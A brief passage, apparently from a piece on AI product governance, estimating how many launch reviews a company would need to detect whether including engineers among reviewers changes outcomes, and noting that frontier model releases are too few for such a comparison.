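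If reviewers without engineers changed 10% of launches and those with engineers changed 20%, a company would need about 200 launches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Meta, which does tens of thousands of product reviews a year, could easily reach that number. A company that releases only a handful of major models a year could not, so evidence about the most powerful models will probably still have to come from individual cases.
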